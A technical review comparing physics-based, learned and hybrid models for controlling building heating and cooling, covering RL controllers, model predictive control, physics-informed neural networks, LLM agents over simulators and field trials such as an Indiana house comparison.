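If the occupants of the house want 20 °C, the Q-network should give a cut to 10 kW a positive advantage, because 10 kW keeps the temperature steady. The world model doesn't simulate the cut, so the Q-network must have learned from experience what such a change does when the temperature is already rising. The network has a separate branch for each fan unit, so in the office it calculates 28 scores at each step instead of 16,384.

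During training, the simulator returns the actual next readings after the agent acts. The world model then also predicts the steps that follow, assuming the new action continues. A fixed formula converts these predictions into rewards for the value estimate. The finished controller used 137.6 kWh in the test period when trained with these predicted rewards and 141.3 kWh when trained without them.

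Yang and colleagues report 11.2% less energy use and 44.2% less discomfort than the best competing controller on each measure. They measure discomfort as the predicted percentage of occupants dissatisfied with the temperature. Both figures come from tests that penalized every controller for changing the fan settings. The table compares results with and without the penalty for five of the ten controllers.

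| Controller | Energy, no penalty | Energy, with penalty | Dissatisfied, no penalty | Dissatisfied, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 138.0 kWh | 137.6 kWh | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| DreamerV3 | 149.4 kWh | 155.0 kWh | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| RL with a long memory, no world model | 149.3 kWh | 158.8 kWh | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Similar Q-network, no world model | 154.6 kWh | 162.7 kWh | 10.9% | 12.9% |
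| MPC with Yang and colleagues' world model | 156.8 kWh | 171.1 kWh | 13.5% | 16.0% |

The penalty made the other four controllers perform worse and hardly affected the new one, which partly explains the new controller's lead in the headline figures. Without the penalty, it still had a clear lead, using 7.6% less energy and causing 28% less discomfort than its best competitor, though each result is an average of only three training runs.

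The MPC controller in the last row planned with the same learned model, so its poor result isn't evidence against MPC with a heat balance, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. It may not be a fair test of planning with a learned model either, because the training data covered only futures with constant settings, and a planner that considers changing the settings would need predictions for futures in which they change.

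The more serious limitation is that all the tests took place in simulation. The office simulator calculates room temperatures from heat capacities and heat flows, with parameters calibrated to a real building. The neural network was therefore learning to imitate an explicit physical model, and its data could include little of the wear and equipment quirks that are much of the reason to use learned models. The second test used EnergyPlus to simulate a data centre in Chicago's climate. In the months between the hot and cold seasons, the controller saved roughly 10% more energy than the strongest competitor.

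The office results do support the argument about occupants. The controller began cooling before people arrived, increased the cooling before they got up and walked around at lunchtime, and turned off a fan in the early evening while its room was empty. It is less certain that many owners could supply the necessary data, because the occupant counts in the real office came from ceiling cameras.

### Google's cooling studies

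Google has tried learned models on working equipment. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that ran the fans and water valves cooling a server floor in a large data centre. The controller uses MPC with a learned model, which Lazic and colleagues call model-based RL.

The model is much simpler than a neural network. It predicts the next temperatures and air pressures as a weighted sum of recent readings and actions:

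x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + D·d[t−1]

Each step lasts 30 seconds. The readings are x, the fan speeds and valve positions are u, and the disturbances d are the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. A, B and D are tables of weights learned entirely from data. The formula resembles the heat balance, but none of the weights represents a thermal resistance. The team used some knowledge of the site to make each sensor's reading depend only on nearby cooling units and to give identical parts of the floor the same weights.

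The training data came from three hours in which every fan speed and valve position drifted at random, within limits that past operation had shown to be safe. The controller then planned with a model learned from this data, optimising about 1,200 settings every 30 seconds. Searching over sequences of actions is therefore practical in some large systems, at least when the model is linear and the settings can vary smoothly.

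Lazic and colleagues also trained the model on a week of ordinary operating data, which had 56 times as many examples as the three hours of exploration data. During that week, the old controllers had kept the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water. A model could predict those records well by learning this fixed difference, without learning what the valves do. Each version of the model ran the floor for about a day. The average cost of fan power and water, in the team's own units, was almost the same: 115.9 with the exploration data and 116.6 with the ordinary data. When the team counted only the times and places where temperature and pressure were close to target, the costs were 110.2 and 117.9. The three hours of exploration seem to have been at least as useful as the week of routine operation, but two single-day tests under different conditions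 can't establish the size of any advantage.

The researchers estimate that their controller could cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9%. They based this on comparing short tests of it with a week of the old controllers, and say a precise figure would need longer experiments. In a test where both kinds of controller aimed for the same targets, the old ones were cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool.

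Luo and colleagues ran longer trials in commercial buildings, where the demand for cooling changes more than in a data centre. One site was a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Their agent, BCOOLER, chooses 12 actions every five minutes, including temperature setpoints and which equipment to run. It generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations. For each one, a group of neural networks predicts the average power use over a short period and the highest or lowest value each of 24 readings will reach. The agent discards combinations that would probably break a limit and usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted power. It also penalises combinations on which the networks disagree, since disagreement suggests that the data contain little information about them.

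BCOOLER's networks predict a few totals and extremes, not the sequence of plant states that leads to them. They can't produce a rollout, so BCOOLER is closer to an agent that learns Q-values than to one with a full world model.

In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, excluding the first two hours after each change of controller. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. The comparison was fairly demanding because the rule-based controllers had been tuned in preparation for the trials. BCOOLER also learned to compensate for some badly calibrated sensors, which is direct evidence that a learned controller can adapt to faults that nobody explicitly modeled.

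The trials give less support to the claim that learning removes the engineering work. At first the networks' predictions hardly changed when the proposed action changed, because the rule-based controller that produced the training data had almost always taken the same actions. The team wrote a few dozen checks based on expert knowledge, such as the fact that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They cut the inputs from 176 sensors to 50. They eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. They wrote rules by hand to decide how many chillers to run, and worked with Trane and the building managers to define 59 limits on the actions. Luo and colleagues conclude that no ready-made RL algorithm would have worked without such changes. The team avoided writing a physical model of each plant,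 but they still had to get to know each plant.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses these trials as its example of RL in commercial cooling, but notes that they were two experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one used in Google's data centres, which makes RL there likely, but they give no results from those data centres.

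### Control without a predictive model

Model-free RL drops step-by-step prediction as well as hand modelling. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) argue that models of data-centre cooling are difficult to design and often lead to poor or unstable control. They say that with RL, engineers need to design only the reward. Their agent performed 22% better than the controller built into EnergyPlus. But like Ruelens and colleagues' model-free agent, it trained on a physical model, in this case an EnergyPlus simulation of a data centre.

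Buildings that respond slowly are hard for such agents to control, because when the effect of an action appears an hour later, the agent has to work out which of a dozen earlier decisions caused it. A longer memory seems to help. In the office tests without the penalty for changing fan settings, the agent with a long memory and no world model matched DreamerV3's energy use.

One possible explanation is that a good enough model-free agent ends up with a world model inside its policy anyway. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as containing one implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*.

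### Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

The theorem is about agents that accept a goal as an input and act to achieve it. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals, such as reaching one state, then taking a certain action, then reaching another state. It can also offer a choice between chains. Richens and colleagues make these assumptions:

- The surroundings have a finite number of states, and the agent can observe the state fully.
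- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions don't change over time.
- For every goal with chains of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A δ of 0.1 means it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem shows that someone who only watches what the agent chooses when given different goals can calculate P, with an error of at most

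√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two bets. Suppose that, because the wind varies, an hour of full heating has a 70% chance of warming a room from 18 to 18.5 °C. The agent can meet its goal either by switching on a lamp and then having the heating succeed at most 60 times in the next 100 attempts, or by leaving the lamp off and having the heating succeed more than 60 times. About 70 successes are likely, so a capable agent leaves the lamp off. The experimenter then repeats the choice with higher thresholds. Once the threshold passes about 70, the agent switches the lamp on first, and that change reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete world model.

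The accuracy depends on the length of the chain the agent can handle. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if n is 101. If n is 2, the error can be as large as 0.68, so the estimate is almost uninformative. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action can do so perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities. They also tested the method on small artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

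*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions by allowing hidden states, which buildings have, and agents that choose actions partly at random. It also requires the agent to succeed at far fewer goals, but the agent must still accept many different goals and do reasonably well at each.

Most building controllers have one fixed objective, usually a mixture of cost and comfort, and no input for giving them another. The assumptions that an agent can reach every state and that its actions always have the same effects also fit buildings poorly. No controller can make a January day warm, and as a chiller slowly clogs, the same actions have different effects.

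A narrow controller may need very little information about its building. The thermostat rule "heat below 19.5 °C, stop above 20.5 °C" works in a house with an R of 2 or 1.8 and with light or heavy walls, so nobody could work out R or C from the rule. A controller that preheats needs more information. The house in the earlier example takes about 5.3 hours at 12 kW to warm from 18 to 20 °C, and a policy that always starts in time must contain that figure in some form. But a leakier, lighter house with an R of 1.8 and a C of 3.6 takes the same 5.3 hours, so the same policy would suit both. If the owners then installed 15 kW heaters, the first house would need 2.4 hours and the second 1.6, and the old policy would contain no information to distinguish them.

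According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that a certain kind of ideal controller doesn't act at random. People often take it to mean that every good controller is in some sense a model of the system it controls, but a controller that does the same thing in every state would also count as a "model" under the theorem.

The newer theorem is more relevant to an agent with a broader job, such as handling new tariffs, grid operators' requests to cut power and different comfort limits without retraining. The closer the agent comes to succeeding at many such goals over long periods, the more it must have learned about how the building responds, even if its designers called it model-free. Richens and colleagues argue for building explicitly model-based agents because an agent with this range of goals can't avoid learning a model anyway. But the model doesn't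 have to be a neural network, and an agent that plans well with a fitted heat balance would also meet the theorem's conditions.

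## The case for combining physics and learning

A heat balance leaves out any effect that has no term in its equations, while an ordinary neural network has to learn even that heating warms a room from data. Supporters of combined models want the equations to supply what engineers already know and the data to supply the rest. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that some researchers expect machine learning to replace physical building simulation, while others object that machine learning explains too little. They also cite a proposal by Deb and Schlueter to combine learned models, RC networks and detailed simulators in one framework that uses the strengths of each.

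There are many ways to combine physics and learning. Some combined models satisfy a physical law in every prediction, while training only brings others closer to satisfying it.

### From corrected equations to a training penalty

Engineers keep the most physics when they start with a fitted heat balance and train a network to correct it:

T_next = T + (Q − (T − T_out)/R)/C + f(sunshine, time of day)

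At 20 °C with 10 kW of heating, the heat balance predicts that the illustrative house will stay at 20 °C. If the thermometer reads 20.3 °C after a sunny hour, the house has gained about 2 kWh that the heat balance doesn't include. The network f learns to add a similar amount whenever the sun is equally strong at that time of day, so nobody has to describe the windows. Because f doesn't receive the heating power Q, an extra kilowatt-hour of heat still raises the predicted temperature by 0.15 °C. If the engineer also feeds Q into f, extra heat is no longer guaranteed to raise the predicted temperature. For example, if the correction fell by 0.2 °C for every extra kilowatt-hour, the predicted temperature would fall by about 0.05 °C.

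An engineer can also give up the heat balance and keep only the direction of the heating effect:

T_next = g(current temperature, past readings, weather) + b·Q, with b = e^w

Here g is a neural network and w is a number that training can set to any value. Since e^w is positive for every w, more heat always gives a warmer prediction, even in weather that never occurs in the training data. The later Swiss home trial used an agent trained on a network with physical constraints of this sort.

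The structure guarantees nothing else. Training could set b to 0.05 °C per kilowatt-hour instead of 0.15, and the controller would then start heating far too early. The network could also predict that an unheated house will warm to 25 °C on a freezing night. Even the direction of heating's effect is guaranteed for only one step. In a rollout, g uses the first predicted temperature to calculate the second, so if g falls when the current temperature rises, the model predicts that extra heat now will make the house colder an hour later. To prevent this, the engineer also has to constrain g to rise with the current temperature.

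Another design leaves the network's predictions unconstrained and adds a final projection layer, which moves them to the nearest values that satisfy the governing equations. Suppose the illustrative house receives 12 kWh of heat in an hour, and the network predicts that 5.2 kWh will warm the house and 9 kWh will leak out. These add up to 14.2 kWh, which is 2.2 kWh too much. The projection layer subtracts 1.1 kWh from each figure, giving 4.1 and 7.9 kWh, which add up to 12 kWh.

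This layer runs with every prediction, so the balance also holds in operation. But the correct figures are 3 and 9. The layer has moved the predicted warming from 0.8 to 0.63 °C, closer to the true 0.46 °C, but has also made a correct estimate of the heat loss wrong. Many real buildings also have heat flows that nobody measures, such as heat from people and appliances. If the equation includes them, the layer can balance it by changing those terms and leave a bad temperature prediction almost unchanged.

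Physics has the weakest hold when it enters only as a penalty in the training loss:

loss = (prediction − data)² + λ × (prediction − heat balance)²

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. With the house at 20 °C and the heating at 12 kW, the heat balance predicts 20.3 °C after an hour. Suppose that people in the training data often opened a window when the heating was at full power, so the data alone favour a prediction of 20.0 °C. The prediction with the lowest loss is then

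(20.0 + λ × 20.3)/(1 + λ)

A weight of 0.2 gives 20.05 °C and a weight of 1 gives 20.15 °C. Even a very large weight does not make the prediction satisfy the heat balance exactly unless the data also satisfy it.

The penalty also applies only during training. In operation, nothing compares the network's predicted temperature with the heat balance. A small average violation on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that the violation will be small on an unusual day. An engineer could add a check that rejects implausible predictions in operation, but the protection would then come from the check rather than the penalty.

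### How ADAPT combines a heat balance with a diffusion model

*ADAPT* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty like this in a world model for heating and cooling. Like the earlier world model from an overlapping team, it holds the action constant. In the simulated Hebei office, it takes half an hour of readings and predicts the next 15 minutes, assuming the fan settings stay the same.

The predictions come from a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, a computer takes a real sequence of future readings and mixes it with random noise:

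noisy sequence = √α × real sequence + √(1 − α) × noise

The sequence is almost intact when α is close to 1 and almost pure noise when α is close to 0. The network takes the noisy sequence and the readings before it as input, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in 20 steps, until a plausible sequence of temperatures remains. Different starting noise gives different forecasts. One might reflect people returning early from lunch, and another the room staying empty. ADAPT's controller takes only one forecast at a time, so it doesn't use the information about uncertainty in the differences between forecasts.

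Yang and colleagues then add a heat balance for each zone i of the building:

C_i × (T_i,next − T_i)/Δt = Σ_j g_ij(T_j − T_i) + k_i(T_out − T_i) + s_i × sunshine + γ_i × people + η_i × u_i × (T_supply − T_i) + d_i

The first terms on the right-hand side are the heat from neighbouring zones, the heat exchanged with the outdoors, and the gains from sunshine and people. The next term is the heating or cooling from the fan unit, where u_i depends on the fan setting and T_supply is the temperature of the water supplied to the unit. The last term, d_i, accounts for whatever the other terms miss. In the illustrative house, k would be 1/R, or 0.5 kW per degree. Training sets the coefficients, but g, k, s, γ and η can't be negative, so in this equation people can only add heat and cold weather can only remove it.

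The heat-balance error is the difference between the two sides. For example, if a generated forecast has the illustrative house warming from 20 to 20.5 °C in an hour with 12 kW of heating, the house would have to store 3.25 kWh. Only 2 kWh of the heat supplied is left after losses, so the error is 1.25 kWh.

The full training loss is

L = L_diff + 0.5 × L_true + 0.2 × L_pred + 0.1 × (sum of d_i²)

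- L_diff is the error in estimating the noise, which trains the diffusion model on the data.
- L_true is the average heat-balance error of the measured temperatures, which fits the coefficients.
- L_pred is the average heat-balance error of the generated temperatures, which pushes the diffusion model towards forecasts that satisfy the fitted equation.
- The last term keeps d_i small. Without it, training could use d_i to make up for physics that the other terms should explain.

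L_true and L_pred use a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few unusual readings, perhaps from an open window, influence the result less than they would under a squared loss.

The restriction to non-negative coefficients applies only to the equation in the penalty, not to the diffusion model that makes the forecasts, so ADAPT can still predict that turning up the cooling will warm the room.

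The temperature readings also determine only the ratios between the equation's coefficients, such as how fast a zone loses heat relative to its heat capacity, because multiplying every coefficient by the same number leaves the equation's predictions unchanged. If all the coefficients shrank to zero, every forecast would satisfy the equation. The published loss doesn't prevent this, so the software presumably fixes or limits some of the coefficients. The penalty evidently had some effect, because removing it made forecasts for an unfamiliar season worse.

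### What the controller does with the forecasts

After training the world model, Yang and colleagues freeze it and train an RL agent in the simulator. As in the earlier study, the agent uses the forecasts to compare actions and to predict the rewards r̂ that will follow if the chosen settings continue. Training combines these rewards into estimates of how good the action was:

G₁ = r + γV₁

G₂ = r + γr̂₁ + γ²V₂

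G₃ = r + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³V₃

In these formulas, r is the real reward, γ = 0.99 gives later rewards slightly less weight, and each V is the agent's estimate of all the rewards that come later. With the team's settings, G₁ gets 20% of the weight, G₂ gets 16% and G₃ gets 64%. The predicted rewards cover only the next few control steps. In the illustrative house, 2 kW of surplus heat raises the temperature by less than 0.1 °C in 15 minutes, and heat can take hours to move through the walls. The agent therefore has to rely on V to estimate most of the rewards over those hours, and the heat-balance penalty doesn't apply to V.

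ADAPT's controller used 138.5 kWh in the office's summer test, under conditions like those in its training data, 7.3% less than the best competing controller. Yang and colleagues also report 30.2% less discomfort. In winter, it used 4.1% less energy than DreamerV3, its closest competitor, and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants was 7.6%, compared with 10.7% for DreamerV3.

These savings may not come from the heat balance, because the team's earlier controller did just as well without one. It used 138.0 kWh with about 7% of occupants dissatisfied, and ADAPT's summer figure for discomfort also works out at about 7%. The two studies seem to have used the same test, because their energy figures for several competitors match to within a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. So in familiar conditions, the diffusion model and the physics together brought no visible improvement. Yang and colleagues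 report a clearer benefit from the physics when the season or climate changes.

The office test probably also favoured this heat balance, because the simulator calculates room temperatures from the same five effects that ADAPT's penalty contains: heat passing through the walls, sunshine, people, neighbouring rooms and the fan units. The equation therefore closely matched the simulator, but it may not match a real office as well.

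A second test used EnergyPlus, whose equations are much more detailed, to simulate a data centre in Stockholm. The controller again saved more energy than the alternatives and kept temperatures closer to their limits, especially in summer. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger sun. This explanation is slightly odd because the building has no windows, though the sun can still heat its roof and walls.

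Model predictive control (MPC) came last in the office tests, but it again planned with the learned model. Its search was also limited to three rounds, each with only 16 plans for seven fan units over six steps.

### Training a policy through the model

An RL agent has to try actions and work out from the rewards which ones helped. In differentiable predictive control (DPC), the model calculates how each action should change. Climate Change AI's 2021 article, written by one of the method's developers, describes first training a model of the building and then using it to train a neural network as the policy.

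The model has separate neural networks for parts of the system such as the walls, the heating equipment and the influence of the weather. Training penalises the model if it predicts unrealistic temperatures or if its simulated building doesn't lose heat as a real one would. The second penalty guards against a serious failure in long rollouts. With the heating off, the illustrative house keeps about 93% of its temperature difference from outdoors each hour. If a network learned 102% instead, it would predict that the unheated house warms from 20 to 32 °C in a day of freezing weather.

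To train the policy, a computer lets it control the model for many steps and adds up the energy cost and the penalties for breaking temperature limits. It then works backwards through the calculation to find how the total would change with each control setting, and from there with each weight θ in the policy:

change in total per unit of θ = Σ_t (change in total per unit of Q_t) × (change in Q_t per unit of θ)

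Suppose a policy heats the illustrative house for six hours but leaves it at 19.5 °C at 07:00, half a degree short. An extra kilowatt would raise the 07:00 temperature by 0.10 °C if added in the first hour and by 0.15 °C if added in the last, because heat added earlier has more time to leak out. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, each extra kilowatt reduces the penalty by about 0.10 in the first hour and 0.15 in the last. If a kilowatt-hour costs 0.12 on the same scale, extra heat is worth buying only in the last hour. Training adjusts the policy accordingly, without trying both options and comparing the rewards.

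Climate Change AI argues that conventional physical simulators can't pass this information back to the policy, so DPC needs a neural model of the building. That is a fair point about large simulation programs, but the example above used only the heat balance. An engineer who already has a fitted RC network could train a DPC policy on it directly.

A trained DPC policy runs quickly because it doesn't search for a new plan every few minutes as MPC does, which suits the cheap processors in many building controllers. But training includes the temperature limits only as penalties, so the policy may violate them slightly to save energy. It may also do worse in situations that the training scenarios didn't cover.

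The developers tested their model on data from a simulated 20-zone office. They trained and checked it on 20 days of data, and it predicted the next ten days with less than half the error of earlier data-driven methods. They also tested DPC policies on the learned model itself and on a physical simulation of a multi-zone building. They report no trial in a real building and say that more work is needed to verify the method's performance there.

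### Language models above a physical model

MPC, RL and DPC all need someone to turn a goal into numbers, but occupants are more likely to write "we're back at seven, please have the house warm", and building operators deal with alarms and maintenance notes. Large language models (LLMs) can read such text, and developers have started to place LLM-based agents above physical models. In the most complete version, the agent reads a goal or an alarm, proposes an action, tests it in a simulator and passes the resulting setpoints to the building's ordinary controls.

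*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, 2026) evaluates an agent that turns a household's preferences into limits for scheduling its appliances. The agent alternates between reasoning and calling software tools, which provide half-hourly electricity prices, weather forecasts and estimates of solar generation.

Given the message about coming home at seven, an agent might tell the optimiser to reach 20 °C by 07:00. The optimiser would calculate from the heat balance that heating must start at 01:00. But if the family meant seven in the evening, the house would be warm and empty all day. The mistake can't be detected from the heat balance, because both plans are physically possible. The agent could catch it by showing the family the exact time and temperature before acting.

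The main reason to put a simulator between the agent and the building is that mistakes in a simulator do little harm. Sherry Yang makes this argument for LLM agents in general in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026). She notes that AI agents have exceeded human performance mainly where actions are easy to try, as in games and mathematics. Where actions are slow, expensive or dangerous, she wants agents to practise mostly in a world model and use the real world sparingly, to collect data and check results. She prefers learned world models because hand-written simulators often differ from reality in ways that make policies trained in them work poorly. Her examples come from robotics, computer use and science, where the physics is often harder to write down than the heat balance of a house.

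*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) connects LLM agents to BESTOpt, a simulator of buildings, heating and cooling equipment, batteries and the grid. BESTOpt itself combines physics and learning, with physical laws built into its machine learning. An orchestrator LLM divides a request into steps and assigns them to 11 specialist agents, which share 72 tools for tasks such as changing a battery's size or starting a simulation. The LLMs choose the tools, their order and the numbers to enter, and BESTOpt calculates the temperatures, energy use and cost.

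In the main example, a building manager asks about adding a 20 kWh battery and cooling equipment that moves 4.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. The manager also asks about then cooling the building by an extra 2 °C for two hours before electricity becomes expensive. The agents simulated an August day with the old equipment, with the new equipment, and with the new equipment and early cooling. The new equipment cut the electricity used for cooling by 8.4%, but the day's total cost rose by 19.5%. The battery charged on a fixed schedule and drew more power from the grid. Early cooling reduced the cost increase to 14.3%.

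The simulator shows why efficient equipment and a bigger battery might not lower the bill, whereas an LLM answering from general knowledge might well have said they would. One day is a poor test of a battery, though, because any extra electricity still stored at midnight counts as a cost without a benefit. The example shows that the agents can set up and compare simulations, but they didn't have to find a good control strategy themselves, because the manager had specified all three changes in advance.

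Jiang and colleagues also ran 3,975 tests of whether the agents chose the expected tools, steps and numbers. Half the runs scored above 70%, and 46% scored below 30%. An early planning mistake usually made the later steps fail. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model tested, was 91 to 95% accurate at every level of difficulty. The other four models were small enough to run on a local computer. Current LLMs are far more capable, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

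The scoring of the tests is a more lasting problem. Under the published formula, tool accuracy is the share of expected tools that the agents used, with no deduction for extra ones, so an agent could change an unrelated setting and still get full marks. The tests also don't measure whether a building would be comfortable or cheap to run.

Jiang and colleagues recommend simpler tools with fixed choices and checked default values, because many of their tools required complicated nested settings and the LLMs often left out a value or put it in the wrong place. A tool that accepts only setpoints between 17 and 24 °C would also stop an agent from requesting 200 °C, whatever the LLM had misunderstood.

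An agent can also do its work before the controller goes into service. In *AutoControl*, an "Expert Agent" designs the control loops for a heating or cooling system. Each is an ordinary local loop with two adjustable numbers, K_p and K_i:

output = K_p × error + K_i × accumulated error

An optimiser then chooses the two numbers by trying many values and moving towards those that best balance comfort and energy use. The team tested the controllers on three simulated systems from BOPTEST and compared them with a standard controller and MPC. After the design stage, the equipment follows a short formula that an engineer can inspect, and no LLM has to make a decision every few minutes.

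In *Carbon-Aware RL-LLM Control for Energy-Efficient Liquid-Cooled HPC Data Centers*, Naug, Ghorbanpour and colleagues give LLMs a larger role in operation. Eight specialised agents manage liquid cooling to reduce carbon emissions. The team tested them on a digital twin (a detailed simulation of a particular site) of the Frontier supercomputer.

Commercial products are also starting to combine learned models with simulation. In October 2026, Honeywell Technologies (2026) launched Forge Cognition, which adds AI agents to its existing building systems. The agents use Nvidia's Nemotron language models to classify alarms, look for signs of failing equipment and coordinate responses. Simulations built with Nvidia's Omniverse software estimate how a change would affect the building. Customers can run the system manually or automate it partly or fully, and operators can override it at any time.

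Honeywell describes the simulations as a way for operators to evaluate changes, which falls short of requiring every automatic action to pass a simulation first. Forge Cognition is being piloted at Nvidia's Voyager campus, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping centre in Singapore, Vanderbilt University and two Honeywell sites, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). The article reports no measured savings or error rates from these pilots.

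Honeywell Technologies estimates a benefit of more than $60 million a year from a related product at the Dangote oil refinery in Nigeria. The product combines agents with physics-based models. The company says the estimate is preliminary and not guaranteed, and that it excludes installation costs.

A cautious owner could introduce such agents in the stages that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe for digital twins. At first the twin only monitors the building while the existing system keeps control. Later it forecasts conditions and suggests setpoints, which still reach the equipment through the ordinary control loops. At that stage, an agent that misreads an alarm could choose a poor setpoint but couldn't command a valve or compressor directly.

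### When the physics or the learning is wrong

Critics of combined models object that they can contain both kinds of error and that one can hide the other. Suppose an engineer sets R to 2 for a house whose true R is 1.8, then trains a correction on data from mild weather, around 10 °C. At 20 °C indoors, the house loses about 0.56 kW more than the heat balance predicts, so the correction learns to subtract 0.09 °C an hour, and the predictions look right. When the outdoor temperature drops to 0 °C, the missing loss doubles to 1.1 kW, and the correction makes up for only half of it.

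If an engineer then discovers the mistake and changes R to 1.8, the model will have a new error, because the network's correction still subtracts 0.09 °C an hour for a loss that the heat balance now includes. Much of the appeal of an explicit physical model is that an engineer can fix it by replacing one wrong number, but in a combined model the engineer may also have to retrain the network.

Supporters reply that the order of training matters. If the engineer first fits R and C as well as the data allow, and then penalises large corrections, the network has less error to correct. ADAPT's penalty on d_i has the same purpose. Running the uncorrected heat balance alongside the combined model also helps. If the correction is suddenly much larger than usual, the operator can see that something has changed, even if not which part is wrong. This check won't catch every mistake, since the constant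 correction of 0.09 °C in the example would raise no alarm.

An inaccurate physical model can also make a good learned model less accurate. In the earlier example of a training penalty, the data gave 20.0 °C and the heat balance gave 20.3 °C. If 20.0 °C is correct, a penalty weight of 0.2 adds an error of 0.05 °C that a purely learned model would have avoided. Too large a penalty weight can also increase error, as it did when the ADAPT team trained its model on winter data and tested it on summer data. A weight of 0.2 reduced the average prediction error from 0.059 with no penalty to 0.049, but a weight of 1 raised it to 0.062.

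A property built into the structure is more dangerous if it's wrong, because no amount of data can correct it. In many ventilation systems, outdoor air mixes with air returning from the rooms. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the temperature of the mixture, where x is the share of outdoor air:

T_mix = x·T_out + (1 − x)·T_return

When return air is at 22 °C and outdoor air is at 10 °C, raising the outdoor-air fraction x from 0.2 to 0.5 cools the mixture from 19.6 to 16 °C. When outdoor air is at 30 °C, the same change warms the mixture from 23.6 to 26 °C. An engineer who had seen only winter data might build in the rule that more outdoor air always cools the mixture. The model would then be wrong on every hot day, even after training on many summers of data.

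It is best to build in only the physics engineers are sure of, such as the fact that heat from a radiator warms a room, and to learn the rest from data. Engineers can choose how much weight to give a less certain equation by testing the model on data it hasn't seen. The benefit of adding physics also depends on how much data is available, since in the real buildings studied by Raisch and colleagues, the RC networks lost their advantage in prediction as the records grew longer. Added physics therefore helps more in a new building with two weeks of records than in one with several years of varied data, where even a slightly wrong equation may do more harm than good.

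## How the approaches compare in trials

The choice between physical and learned models matters to a building's owner only if it changes the energy bill, comfort or engineering work. Few researchers have compared the two side by side in a real building. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests of MPC or RL and found only two that tested both. The Indiana trial by Mulayim and colleagues appears to be the first comparison in an occupied house.

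### A month with each controller in Indiana

The 1920s house has 208 m² of floor space. In the winter of 2022–23, the team alternated between MPC and an ordinary thermostat with a constant setpoint. The model-based RL controller ran two years later, from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The team kept only the days on which one controller ran for at least 20 hours, which left 23 days of MPC, 23 of RL and 65 of the thermostat.

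Because the weather differed between these days, they fitted a straight line to the daily electricity use under each controller:

daily electricity use = slope × (9.78 °C − average outdoor temperature)

For each degree the weather gets colder, heating takes another 5.25 kWh a day under the thermostat, 4.29 under MPC and 4.14 under RL. Based on these rates, MPC saves 18.1% and RL 20.9% compared with the thermostat. On a day that averages 0 °C, heating takes 51 kWh under the thermostat, 42 under MPC and 41 under RL.

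Part of that saving came from keeping the house cooler. To remove this effect, the team repeated the calculation using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature instead of outdoor temperature alone.

| | Thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% confidence interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Saving, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference (95% confidence interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
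| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

RL's saving shrinks by more than half. According to the second fit, sunshine, people and appliances keep the house about 9.8 °C warmer than outdoors without the heat pump. On a 0 °C day, the heat pump must then add 10.1 degrees to keep the house at 19.9 °C, but only 8.5 degrees to keep it at 18.3 °C, which is 16% less. So the occupants could have got most of RL's saving by turning the old thermostat down by 1.6 °C.

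The trial doesn't show which controller saves more. The true difference could be anywhere from 25 percentage points in RL's favour to 20 in MPC's by the first calculation, and from 2 points in RL's favour to 9 in MPC's by the second. Uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of days, so measuring the difference to within 3 points would take more than 1,200 days with each controller by the first calculation and about 80 by the second.

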